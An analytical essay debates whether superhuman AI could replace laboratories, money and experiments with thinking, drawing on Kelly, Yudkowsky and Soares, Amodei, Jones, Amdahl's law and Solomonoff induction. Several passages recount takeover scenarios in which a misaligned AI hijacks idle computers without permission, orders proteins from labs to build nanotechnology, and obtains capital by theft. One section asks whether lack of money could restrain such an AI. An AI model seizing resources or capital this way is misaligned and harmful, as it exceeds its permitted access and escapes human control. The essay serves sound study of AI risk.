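# Whether superhuman intelligence can substitute for capital and physical experimentation

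## The claim, the objection and the terms

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much of science and engineering a mind can do by thinking alone. Some expect a superhuman AI, meaning a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, to invent new technology with few laboratories, little money and hardly any trial and error. Others expect it to have better ideas than human researchers but to wait for test results and machinery much as they do. The answer bears on how fast AI could change the physical world, and on whether an AI with hostile aims would need much money to do harm.

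In *Thinkism*, a blog essay from late 2008, the technology writer Kevin Kelly quotes an early and extreme version of the optimistic view. He credits it only to "Singularitans", people who expect self-improving machines to transform technology almost at once. In the scenario, a smarter-than-human AI takes over all the idle computing power on the internet within hours. It spends a few more hours on the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, which is to predict the shape a newly designed chain of amino acids will take. It then emails rush orders to a dozen online laboratories that make such chains, and a courier delivers the proteins two days later. When mixed together, they assemble themselves into a tiny device that is controlled by sound and can build more advanced nanotechnology (machinery at the scale of molecules).

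Most of the time in this story is spent waiting for the mail. Only the mixing has an uncertain physical outcome, and it works on the first try.

Kelly predicts that "not much" will happen the day after such an AI appears. He accepts that people could build a machine smarter than themselves and that it would speed up science, but he thinks the scenario rests on "a confusion between intelligence and work". He uses the name *thinkism* for the belief that a problem can be solved just by thinking about it cleverly enough. On ageing, for example, he argues that no intelligence could learn how the human body works by reading the whole scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary facts. "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data," he writes. Somebody has to run the experiments, and experiments on living things take at least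 days, and often months or years, because cell metabolism runs at its own rate. Particle physics also requires apparatus, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly's point about calendar time is hard to dispute for any single experiment. The point about reading is closer to a guess, because Kelly offers no measure of how much the existing literature already implies, and people have sometimes missed things for centuries. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives the example of hot-air balloons. It says the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had all the necessary technology, yet the first historic flight came in 1783. Anyone who had thought of the idea earlier would still have had to build a balloon and test it. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives the example of a chimp that feels safe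 up a tree because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. This is a fair warning against declaring things impossible for a more intelligent mind, but it gives less support to the idea that intelligence can replace equipment, since somebody had to make everything on that list.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would be lethal, but they concede part of Kelly's case. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that even very intelligent reasoners "must occasionally wait for experimental results to come back". They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the ride to twelve minutes and the whole trip to seventy-two,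 making the trip only two and a half times faster. Even an infinitely fast car would make it only three times faster.

But they think the analogy makes things look worse than they are, because "the ability to think trades off against the need for experimental results". A shopper who thinks harder can shorten the hour in the shop by writing a better list, or avoid it by remembering that the cupboard is full. Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways a researcher might do the equivalent, from finding quicker tests to rereading old data. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement, they conclude that the tests would probably "not be much hindrance" to a superintelligence. Their examples don't establish how much thought can replace a week in the laboratory, or whether thought can keep replacing tests until almost none are needed. Most of the dispute is about those two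 questions.

A recent form of the objection does not depend on Kelly's guess about the literature. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, grants that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at almost every scientific task that a computer can host. DeBardeleben also accepts much of the reply that capable systems would lower the cost of choosing experiments and checking results, but maintains a narrower limit: "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." This leaves open how far a superhuman AI could get with the measurements people already have. It also leaves pure mathematics out of the dispute, since there the problem, the search and the decisive check all fit inside a computer. DeBardeleben's example is OpenAI's release, in October 2026, of 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model produced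 from about 4,000 open problems. Some may contain errors, but finding them does not require a laboratory.

### What the terms mean

Kelly's collider, slow cell and missing data are different obstacles, and intelligence might overcome one but not another. A bakery provides a simple example of how they differ.

*Capital* is money and what it buys, including laboratories, machines, factories, materials and computing hardware. The baker's capital is the oven, the flour and the savings that paid for both. Because computing hardware is capital, an AI that thinks longer in order to test less is often using one kind of capital to save another. The AI in Kelly's scenario avoids paying for hardware by using other people's idle computers without permission.

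A *physical experiment* means changing something in the world to find out what happens, rather than calculating it. For example, a baker might halve the yeast to see whether the loaf still rises.

*Simulation* means computing what a system will do from known laws. For example, heating a litre of water from 20°C to 100°C takes about 335 kilojoules, so a simple calculation shows, without an experiment, that a two-kilowatt kettle will boil it in a little under three minutes, ignoring losses. *Learned prediction* means forecasting a result with a model fitted to many past measurements. A baker does this when using sales from the last hundred Saturdays to decide how many rolls to make this Saturday. Simulation fails when the laws are unknown or too laborious to compute. Learned prediction doesn't require known laws, but it fails when the new case is unlike the old ones.

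Both also depend on past experiments. Kelly anticipates the appeal to simulation and answers that people must still test the simulation against the real cell, at the speed of the cell's own processes. A reader of his essay objects that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already work with "digital twins" of the physical world, and that where such a model exists, experimenting on it is thinking. Kelly and the reader can both be right. DeBardeleben argues that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before any laboratory work, while real-world measurements show where its results can be trusted.

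*Serial time* is elapsed time that parallel work cannot shorten, because each step needs the result of the last. Dough has to rise before it goes into the oven, and hiring ten bakers doesn't make it rise sooner. A baker who adjusts a recipe after tasting each loaf also has to bake the loaves one after another.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns this into a small model. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, imagines an agent that tests hypotheses one after another. With probability β, which stands for its intelligence, the agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and has a chance *r* of landing on a useful one. Its chance of a useful test is therefore

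β + (1 − β)*r*.

If one hypothesis in ten is good, an agent with β = 0.9 chooses well 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 chooses well 19% of the time, so the cleverer agent advances about 4.8 times as fast. As good hypotheses become rarer, its advantage approaches a limit of nine, the ratio of the two βs. Each test takes the same time whichever agent chose it. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser needed about nine tests' worth of time to find every available improvement, which was 902 units when a test lasted 100 units and 9.4 units when a test lasted one.

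The model shows what follows from Kelly's premise, but it can't support the premise, because Luuk fixes the length of a test in advance. Whether intelligence can shorten tests, or run many of them at once, is the point Yudkowsky and Soares dispute. The ceiling of nine also depends on the number chosen for the weaker agent. In another run, Luuk sets that agent at β = 0.0009, and the ceiling rises to a thousand. If human scientists are very poor at choosing experiments, a superhuman AI could gain a great deal by choosing better ones, even if it couldn't speed any of them up.

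Thinking, like experimentation, involves steps that must happen in order. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that adding AI agents does not shorten the time needed for a chain of conceptual breakthroughs. If each agent thought faster, the chain would take less time, but a cell culture would not grow any faster.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that intelligence can replace money or experiments may mean that it makes the input unnecessary (eliminating), reduces how much of the input the work requires (economising), or gets the input from somebody else (obtaining). Kelly's scenario switches between these meanings within a few lines. Calculation eliminates the trial and error of protein design, but the AI has to obtain the use of computers and laboratories, which all belong to other people.

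A drug search with invented figures shows how far apart the claims are. A human team would make 1,000 candidate compounds and test each in the laboratory for $10,000, or $10 million in all.

Suppose the published papers together contain enough evidence to identify the right compound, and an AI that has read them all can name it. The search then needs no more laboratory tests, so the eliminating claim is true. But the same AI might be no better than a chemist at choosing experiments when the papers don't contain the answer, which would make the economising claim false. It might also be unable to raise money, which would make the obtaining claim false.

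Or suppose the AI can use the papers to narrow the field to ten compounds but no further. The cost of testing falls from $10 million to $100,000. Only the economising claim is true in this case, because some tests are still necessary and the drug stays undiscovered if nobody will give the AI $100,000.

If the AI instead has no talent for chemistry, it needs all 1,000 tests at full price. It earns the $10 million through paid work online or persuades investors to provide it. In this case only the claim about obtaining is true, because the AI gets its drug without replacing any experiments.

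Serial time differs from the other inputs because an AI cannot get it from anyone. If each test takes three months, an AI can spend $10 million to run a thousand of them at once and still wait three months for the results. If the chemists need ten rounds, each designed from the results of the last, the work takes two and a half years however much money the AI has. Only fewer rounds or a faster test would shorten it.

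Present systems give some support to economising and rather less to the other two. DeBardeleben describes Google's Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents that debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, including new uses for existing drugs. Human experts chose which proposals to test, and researchers tested them in the laboratory. The ranking may have spared researchers some tests, but they still had to run others, in laboratories that people supplied.

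Sorted this way, the positions are closer than they sound. Kelly denies that a superhuman AI could eliminate experiments, but he hopes it will make discovery significantly faster, and he doesn't discuss whether an AI could get somebody to build it a collider. Kelly (2017) still counts the belief that a superintelligence "can solve most of our problems" among five assumptions that lack evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend economising, and claim elimination for cases in which old data already hold the answer. *Think Twice* moves from economising to obtaining. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, and also that an AI could amass capital and spend it on research. The LessWrong discussion *Against intelligence* makes the bluntest claim about obtaining, that a superintelligence with an internet connection could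 do every remote job on earth at once.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a middle position. It judges a century of technological progress within a decade more likely than not, even allowing for experiments and physical capital. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar estimate for biology. The paper allows for physical obstacles by assuming that they raise the necessary research effort by a further factor of ten. That margin is generous if enough extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, but no factor is large enough if it can't.

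### Why it matters for an AI without money

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Whether a lack of money would hold it back depends on which of the claims is true. In an early takeover story quoted in the LessWrong post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the superintelligence doesn't bother with "the digital counters that humans call money" and goes straight to designing proteins. (The post criticises a related story that Yudkowsky told in 2022.) The superintelligence then emails an order to a commercial laboratory, which would charge for the work. It would therefore still need a small sum or a stolen account, though not a fortune.

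If intelligence eliminates the need for capital and tests, a lack of money hardly restrains a superhuman AI. If intelligence only economises on them, the strength of the restraint depends on how much the AI still needs, which might be $100,000 or a factory. An AI that can obtain capital by earning, borrowing or stealing it does not stay poor, so a lack of money is hard to rely on as a safeguard. However, the AI has to deal with employers, lenders and suppliers, who can refuse it or report it if they notice what they are dealing with.

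## What it means for intelligence to substitute for something else

Computer scientists know the arithmetic of the shopping trip in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* as Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much extra processors will help a program when part of it still has to run one step at a time. If a share p of the original time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

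1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times faster. The shopper spends two thirds of the trip on the road, so for a car ten times faster than the horse the formula gives 1 / (1/3 + 2/30), or 2.5. As s grows without limit, p/s shrinks to nothing and the gain approaches 1 / (1 − p), which here is three.

In research, faster thinking shortens the time spent thinking but not the time spent waiting for results. If thinking takes up half of a project's time, speeding it up can at most double the speed of the project. If thinking takes up 90% of the time, the project can go up to ten times faster, and at 99%, up to a hundred times faster. Past a certain point, further increases in thinking speed hardly matter. If half the project is waiting, going from thought a hundred times faster than a human's to thought a million times faster shortens the project by about 1%.

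But Amdahl's law treats the waiting time as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute this, arguing that more thinking can reduce the need for tests. Modeling their claim requires a formula in which more of one input can make up for less of another.

### A formula for replacing one input with another

Economists often use this one:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is the output of research over some period, K is capital and experiments, L is cognitive work, and a is the weight on K, between 0 and 1. The number r determines how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If cognitive work becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will increase the amount of cognitive work it uses per experiment, and the elasticity is the percentage increase.

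When a = 0.5 and K = L = 1, output is also 1. A superhuman AI could then supply more and more L while K stays fixed. With r = −1, an elasticity of 0.5, output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/L), so it can at most double. This is Amdahl's law again, for a project that spends half its time waiting. (The shopping trip is the same formula with a = 1/3 and L = 10.) With r = −0.2, the elasticity is 0.83 and the ceiling on output is 0.5 to the power −5, which is 32. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

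The table shows how many times output grows when only cognitive work increases.

| Elasticity (r) | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (−3) | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 (−1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 (0) | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 (0.5) | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

With ten times the thinking, elasticities of 0.5 and 0.83 give fairly similar gains, 1.8-fold and 2.8-fold. With a million times the thinking, the gains are 2-fold and 24-fold. The dispute is therefore hard to settle by observing present AI systems, because a modest increase in cognitive work produces modest gains under nearly every assumption in the table.

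The ceilings also show how far thinking can reduce the need for experiments. To match its original output with unlimited thinking, a laboratory needs half its original K if the elasticity is 0.5, and a thirty-second of it if the elasticity is 0.83. The hypothetical drug search, in which an AI cut a thousand tests to ten, would require an elasticity of about 0.87 or more. Eliminating experiments altogether would require an elasticity above 1, because at 1 or below, output is zero when K is zero, whatever the value of L.

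Obtaining capital is different again, because it raises K without changing the elasticity. In this formula, doubling both inputs doubles output, so an AI that doubles its laboratories also doubles the ceiling on its output. A low elasticity therefore limits an AI only while something keeps its K low.

The formula is an accounting device and can't be used to determine the elasticity. It also combines a mouse, a furnace and a particle accelerator into one quantity, and it assumes that the tenth experiment is as easy to avoid as the first. Laboratories can probably drop redundant tests quite easily and then find that a few of the remaining ones are very hard to do without.

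The economist Benjamin Jones gives a more detailed version in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He divides research into many tasks, some for people and some for machines, and asks how a laboratory with a fixed budget would divide its money between them. He counts AI among the machines, along with microscopes and centrifuges. He reports that for the median scientific or technical field, estimates put the number corresponding to r near −1, an elasticity of about 0.5.

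The estimates come from differences in the people who worked on a project, so they are evidence about how far a strong researcher can make up for a weak one. There's no particular reason to expect thought to replace tests at the same rate. AI research needs separate estimates because its scarce input is research compute.

With bottlenecks of that strength, Jones calculates that progress would go 2.25 times faster if machines became infinitely productive at all the tasks they already perform. About two thirds of research spending goes to people and a third to everything else. The better machines alone would make progress 1.5 times faster, and the laboratory could then spend the money it saved on hiring 50% more people, for another factor of 1.5. If AI accounts for only half of the machine tasks, and the rest still depend on accelerators, buildings and so on, progress would go only 1.44 times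 faster.

Taking over people's work has a far larger effect. In the same model, infinitely capable machines that also take over a quarter of the human tasks raise the pace at most fourfold. If they take over 90% of those tasks, the limit is 225-fold, though Jones adds that it would be lower if telescopes and centrifuges did not improve. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to do about half of what human researchers now do, however well it performs the tasks it already has. A superhuman AI would by definition do nearly all the cognitive tasks. The remaining work needs hands and instruments, and the model does not estimate how much of it there is.

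Jones also argues informally that bottlenecks are strong. Inverting one of the large matrices that economists use in regression analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up to match. This is good evidence about tools that do one thing, but weaker evidence about a superhuman AI. Much of what held economics back may have been other kinds of thinking, such as recognizing that a matrix was the wrong thing to study, which a program that inverts matrices can't do.

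### The short run and the long run

An elasticity depends on how much time people have to change their methods. When the price of petrol doubles, a commuter still drives the same car to the same office the next morning and pays the higher price. Within five years, the commuter can buy an electric car or move closer to work. The elasticity is low in the short run because most things stay fixed, and it rises over time as more of them can change.

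A laboratory is in a similar position. This month, an AI adviser can only help it make good use of the mice, incubators and procedures it already has. Over several years, the AI might design an instrument that gets ten measurements from a sample instead of one, or a test on cells that replaces a test on animals. The laboratory's elasticity could then be 0.5 over one year and 0.83 over ten. In the example above, that raises the ceiling from 2 to 32 without adding any laboratories, and new buildings and machines would raise it further.

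Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Human Genome Project as an example of people working on their own bottlenecks. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment. So researchers can greatly improve the rate at which effort turns into results. But the better equipment was itself capital, and the project still took thirteen years. A faster-thinking team would presumably have reached the good methods sooner, but we can't tell from the example how much sooner.

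Reaching the long run also takes time in the laboratory. Before researchers can trust a cell test in place of an animal test, they have to compare its results with results in animals, and the animal experiments take as long as they usually do. The short-run elasticity therefore partly determines how soon the long run arrives.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes asking of any task how much being smarter helps with it, and over what period. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence", after the economist's marginal returns to labour or land. He gives the example of an air force in which every plane already has a pilot, so that recruiting another adds very little.

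His guess at what plays the part of the planes has five items:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own rate, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than a present-day computer.
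- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's habits all slow the use of new technology.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy.

These limits differ in what would ease them. More laboratories and instruments would reduce the shortage of data and, to some extent, the waiting. More money would not make chaotic systems predictable or change the speed of light, so complexity and physical law limit an AI however much capital it has. Constraints from humans depend partly on the AI's aims. Amodei assumes that an AI with good aims would not want to break laws or harm people to save time. A misaligned AI might be willing to, but his forecasts describe what happens if things go well.

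He thinks the other factors will hold intelligence back heavily at first, but that over time it "increasingly routes around" them, for example by finding a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or by getting the bigger accelerator built. Only physical laws are absolute limits. This is the difference between short-run and long-run elasticity, and he says the key question is how fast the change happens and in what order.

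For biology, Amodei imagines AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, and can direct laboratory work through robots or people. He expects them to produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most of them are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

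He gives several reasons. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the projects were small and began as afterthoughts, so money can't have been the main constraint. And some discoveries might have been made much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes in general.

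CRISPR is the best of these examples because the delay looks like a shortage of insight, which is what a superhuman AI would supply. But Amodei doesn't say how much of the 25 years was spent waiting for the idea and how much was spent waiting for other discoveries and tools. The list of successes also leaves out clever, scrappy projects that failed when tested. The tenfold figure should be treated as a guess, which is how he presents it.

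The formula gives some idea of how optimistic the guess is. With practically unlimited thinking and the same laboratories as before, a ceiling of ten requires an elasticity of about 0.77 if experiments and equipment have a weight of one half. If the elasticity is 0.5, as in Jones's median field, their weight can be only a tenth. Neither combination is absurd. But anyone who believes that, in biology, the weight is one half and the elasticity is 0.5 has to reject Amodei's forecast, unless the number of laboratories also grows several times over.

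Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same hundredfold acceleration. He thinks that experiments and hardware need a certain number of rounds in sequence, each with a delay that no amount of thought can remove. Many projects can go through their rounds in parallel, so a decade might produce enormous progress, but a single year might end before the first few rounds are finished.

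Some of his critics argued in 2026 that he underrates minds far beyond the human level. They say he describes systems somewhat smarter than the smartest people, then treats the limits those systems would meet as limits on intelligence in general. They point out that people already differ greatly in what they can discover, although every human brain runs on about twenty watts. They argue it would be a strange coincidence if the returns to intelligence ran out just above the best human minds. One critic adds that the known laws of physics would fit on a postcard, so most experiments only spare people computation they can't carry out. Another participant answers that the laws don't specify the starting conditions, so a mind that knew all of physics would still have to find out what a dog is.

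Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter, but he thinks the extra intelligence will matter less and less as other things become scarce. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, he is right about the quantity of intelligence. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, a trillion times as much thinking doubles output, but so does a million times as much. In that case, critics can't refute him just by assuming more intelligence.

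They can win it if a much better mind also gets more out of each experiment. Suppose it learns from one test what human scientists learn from ten. Each unit of K then counts as ten, and the ceiling rises tenfold, from 2 to 20 or from 32 to 320. Luuk's simple model already had a similar effect, since the agent that chose its tests better made more progress with the same number of them. The limit on this gain depends on how much people miss in a given observation. Neither Amodei nor his critics estimate that, so the critics' case is a good reason to doubt his ceiling but not much help in locating the true one.

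### Where most of the work is thinking

If argument can't settle the disagreement between Amodei and his critics, the next best option is to compare fields. Jones expects superhuman AI to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, and to do much less in drug development or particle physics, where a large share of the work is experiment. The weight a on K in the formula captures this difference. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is ten if K carries a tenth of the weight, and 1.1 if it carries nine tenths. At 0.83, the ceiling rises to 100,000 in the first case but only to 1.7 in the second, so even a fairly generous elasticity doesn't help much in a field that is nine tenths experiment.

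Mathematics in 2026 roughly fits this prediction. The model behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts didn't have to wait for laboratory experiments, so it could move from one problem to the next as fast as it could reason. The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of progress, though, because a few of them may matter more than all the rest. The model also still needed a lot of computing hardware.

Software should be nearly as favourable, and the measurements there are much better. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types;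 agents that write code alongside the programmer; and agents that complete a task alone.

With all three, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save as they go, rose by 180%, but the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50% and the number of versions they released by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps during their first three months.

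They attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. Their figures fit an elasticity of 0.25 between what the AI produces and the human effort that follows it. In the two-input example, that elasticity would cap output at 1.26 times its starting level. Their own model chains several stages together, so this 26% gain is close to their 30% partly by luck, but it does show roughly how tight the bottleneck is.

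The 0.25 figure is easy to misuse as evidence about whether thought can replace experiments, because the scarce input in this study was itself thought. It was human cognitive work, such as reviewing code, that the AI tools of 2022 to 2026 did not yet do well enough without supervision. A superhuman AI could presumably do it. Demirer and colleagues say the constraint may loosen if later tools write code that needs less review or take over more of the later stages. The study is strong evidence that being very good at one part of a job is not enough, but weak evidence about what happens when a system is good at all the thinking in it.

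The result on usage is harder to dismiss. The new apps may have been bad, in which case better AI would fix the problem. But people may also need time to find and try new software, and a better programmer wouldn't change that. The data don't distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, and measure quality only through ratings and downloads.

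So even a field that consists mostly of thinking will gain a lot from AI only if the AI can do nearly all of that thinking, including the checking, and people want and adopt the result. Mathematics comes closer to meeting both conditions, since a computer can often check a proof and a proof doesn't need customers.

Fields also depend on one another. Jones points out that growth in the whole economy depends more on the areas where progress is slow than on those where it is fast, so there are bottlenecks beyond those within research. Proving many more theorems, for example, doesn't by itself make steel cheaper. Even so, he doesn't conclude that the effect would be small. If AI raised yearly productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, again a modest factor of 1.44, people would be about 50 times as rich after 150 years as they are today.

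### More research effort and smarter researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) provides a large body of evidence on what happens when an industry spends more and more on research. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held steady for decades, but by the end of the period studied, each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Research effort also rose, and its productivity fell, in every other area the paper examined.

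The 18-fold increase in research that only kept progress where it was includes spending on equipment and materials as well as brainpower. Clancy's OECD review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, explains that Bloom and colleagues count "effective" researchers by dividing research spending by a scientist's wage. An industry that spends $80 million when scientists earn $80,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment and materials and it employs only 500. The measure therefore combines a chip company's engineers with its laboratory machinery, so nobody can tell from it how much more thought would have helped if the machinery had stayed the same.

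The study also measures growth in the number of researchers, not in their ability. Eighteen ordinary engineers may duplicate much of each other's work or split it into small pieces, while one much more capable engineer might find a different way to make the chip. The study can't confirm or rule this out, because it counted only human researchers.

The fall in research productivity can be interpreted in different ways, as Clancy shows with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from about 100 to about 150. Annual growth fell from 1.5% to 1%, which suggests that ideas got harder to find if steady effort should produce steady percentage growth, but not if it should add the same number of bushels each year. Other critics object that the biggest advances come from new kinds of technology, which isn't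 captured by measures like transistor density. The fall may also be due partly to institutions, such as the way universities reward citations, rather than to ideas being inherently harder to find.

Even allowing for these objections, a burst of progress may fade. Across most of the measures in Clancy's review, steady percentage growth has needed ever more research effort. If that continues, a sudden increase in the supply of thought will speed up progress most at the beginning and less later, as the easier improvements run out. Jones reaches the same conclusion for chips and for economic growth as a whole. An AI that kept getting smarter could offset the decline for a while, as the growing number of human researchers has done since the 1970s. But the eighteenfold rise doesn't show how much smarter the AI would have to get, or how much of the rise it could have avoided by thinking harder and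 buying fewer machines.

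## Learning more from data that already exist

The easiest way to avoid an experiment is to find its result in existing measurements. Kelly doubted that the scientific literature contains enough for this. Yudkowsky had taken nearly the opposite view a few months earlier in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that makes an argument.

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as in ours. One day the stars start to brighten and dim, one star a second, and people realise the pattern is a coded picture. It takes seven weeks to arrive, and the next comes ten years later, so the cleverest people on the planet have a decade to think about the first. They end up with two theories, that the picture shows objects in five-dimensional space or that it records a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to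 a fixed rule. The second picture is strong evidence against the automaton theory. The third gives them their first information about acceleration and forces a major revision of their physics, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

Humanity eventually concludes that it lives in a computer simulation run by aliens who think more slowly and are not very bright. People talk the aliens into giving them internet access, read the aliens' physics papers, and build tiny machines from mail-order ingredients, much like the AI in Kelly's scenario. All this takes three days in the aliens' time.

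Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory, in which mass curves space and time, and falling objects follow the curve. Three frames are the fewest that can show an object speeding up. Yudkowsky adds that the theory might rank behind Newton's but would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

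The story suggests that intelligence can greatly reduce the need for observations, but not eliminate it. Its geniuses spend ten years on the first picture and still can't rule out a wrong theory until the second one arrives. When they later act in the aliens' world, they rely on papers about experiments that the aliens did.

### The ideal behind the claim

Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. In it, every hypothesis is a computer program that prints a stream of data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves its weight. The reasoner discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far, then predicts the next observation by averaging the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights.

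Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. One surviving program prints 01 for ever. Another prints 01 five times and then only ones, and suppose it is 20 bits longer. Both fit the data perfectly, but the first has about a million times the weight, so the reasoner expects a 0 next. A theory that is 20 bits longer can still win, but only with at least 20 bits of evidence in its favour.

Yudkowsky accepts that data have limits even for this ideal reasoner. One more bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and it carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. A phone photograph contains millions of bits and the equations of general relativity might take a few thousand to write down, but a program that reproduces the photograph also has to describe the apple, the lighting and the camera, and most of the bits are about those. Comparing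 the totals therefore overstates how much information a single photograph holds for picking out the equations.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Some programs take a very long time to print the next digit and others never print it, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general method can always tell them apart. Putting a time limit on every program makes the procedure computable but not practical, because there are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits and only around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. So a real reasoner, however intelligent, has to ignore nearly all hypotheses and use what it already knows to decide which ones to consider.

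The main objection in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, is that a conclusion can follow from the data and still take far too long to reach. For example, a map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through 200 cities, but trying every route would take longer than the age of the universe. The essay also argues that concepts build on one another, so a mind that starts with no knowledge must learn simpler concepts before it can work out gravity.

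The argument about concepts is convincing. Einstein needed two centuries of mechanics and Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, which was then about sixty years old. The route-finding example is less convincing, and the essay acknowledges that the comparison is loose. In 2006, mathematicians found the shortest tour of 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest by ruling out huge families of routes without trying them, so good ideas can save an enormous amount of calculation. A superhuman AI trained on human writing would also start with human concepts, so it wouldn't have to learn from nothing.

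### What three frames leave open

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, objects that the frames don't contain the answer at all. titotal grants that two or three frames would tell an AI a good deal. It might infer that objects exist, that they move in three dimensions and that their speed can change. After that, the returns diminish quickly. The 2,001st frame of the same fall adds almost nothing to the first 2,000, just as a 400-megapixel camera is no better than a toy one in a dark room with the lens cap on.

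Many different laws would produce the same frames. The camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might have some unseen property like electric charge. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an object outside the frame that is about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple. A video of two apples would seem to count against this explanation, because they fall side by side without visibly moving towards each other.

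The gravitational attraction between two apples is far too weak for a webcam to show. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is a tenth of that, apparently because the calculation leaves out the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times as hard. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep the air still.

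The differences between Newton's gravity and Einstein's are harder still to detect. titotal also reveals that the essay's two sample pictures, of an apple and some grass, are computer graphics made with code that includes neither theory. An AI that confidently deduced relativity from them would have been fooled.

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he only claimed the AI would consider relativity as one hypothesis among others. titotal acknowledges this reading but thinks the passage implies more, and argues that what matters is whether the AI could use the knowledge to achieve anything.

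Yudkowsky may well be right on the modest reading. A mind that had explored every sort of geometry for its own sake could plausibly have relativity on a list of a thousand possible laws. Satellite navigation needs corrections from relativity, so the mind couldn't design such a system from the list without knowing which law to apply. But it could work out where the laws disagree and ask for measurements that would tell them apart. If each measurement halved the list, ten would be enough. So even the modest claim matters, although it is only a claim about needing fewer tests.

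As titotal says, a real AI would have far more information than a few frames of video. It could read about relativity in an encyclopedia. A more useful test is whether people have used good existing data to discover something nobody knew.

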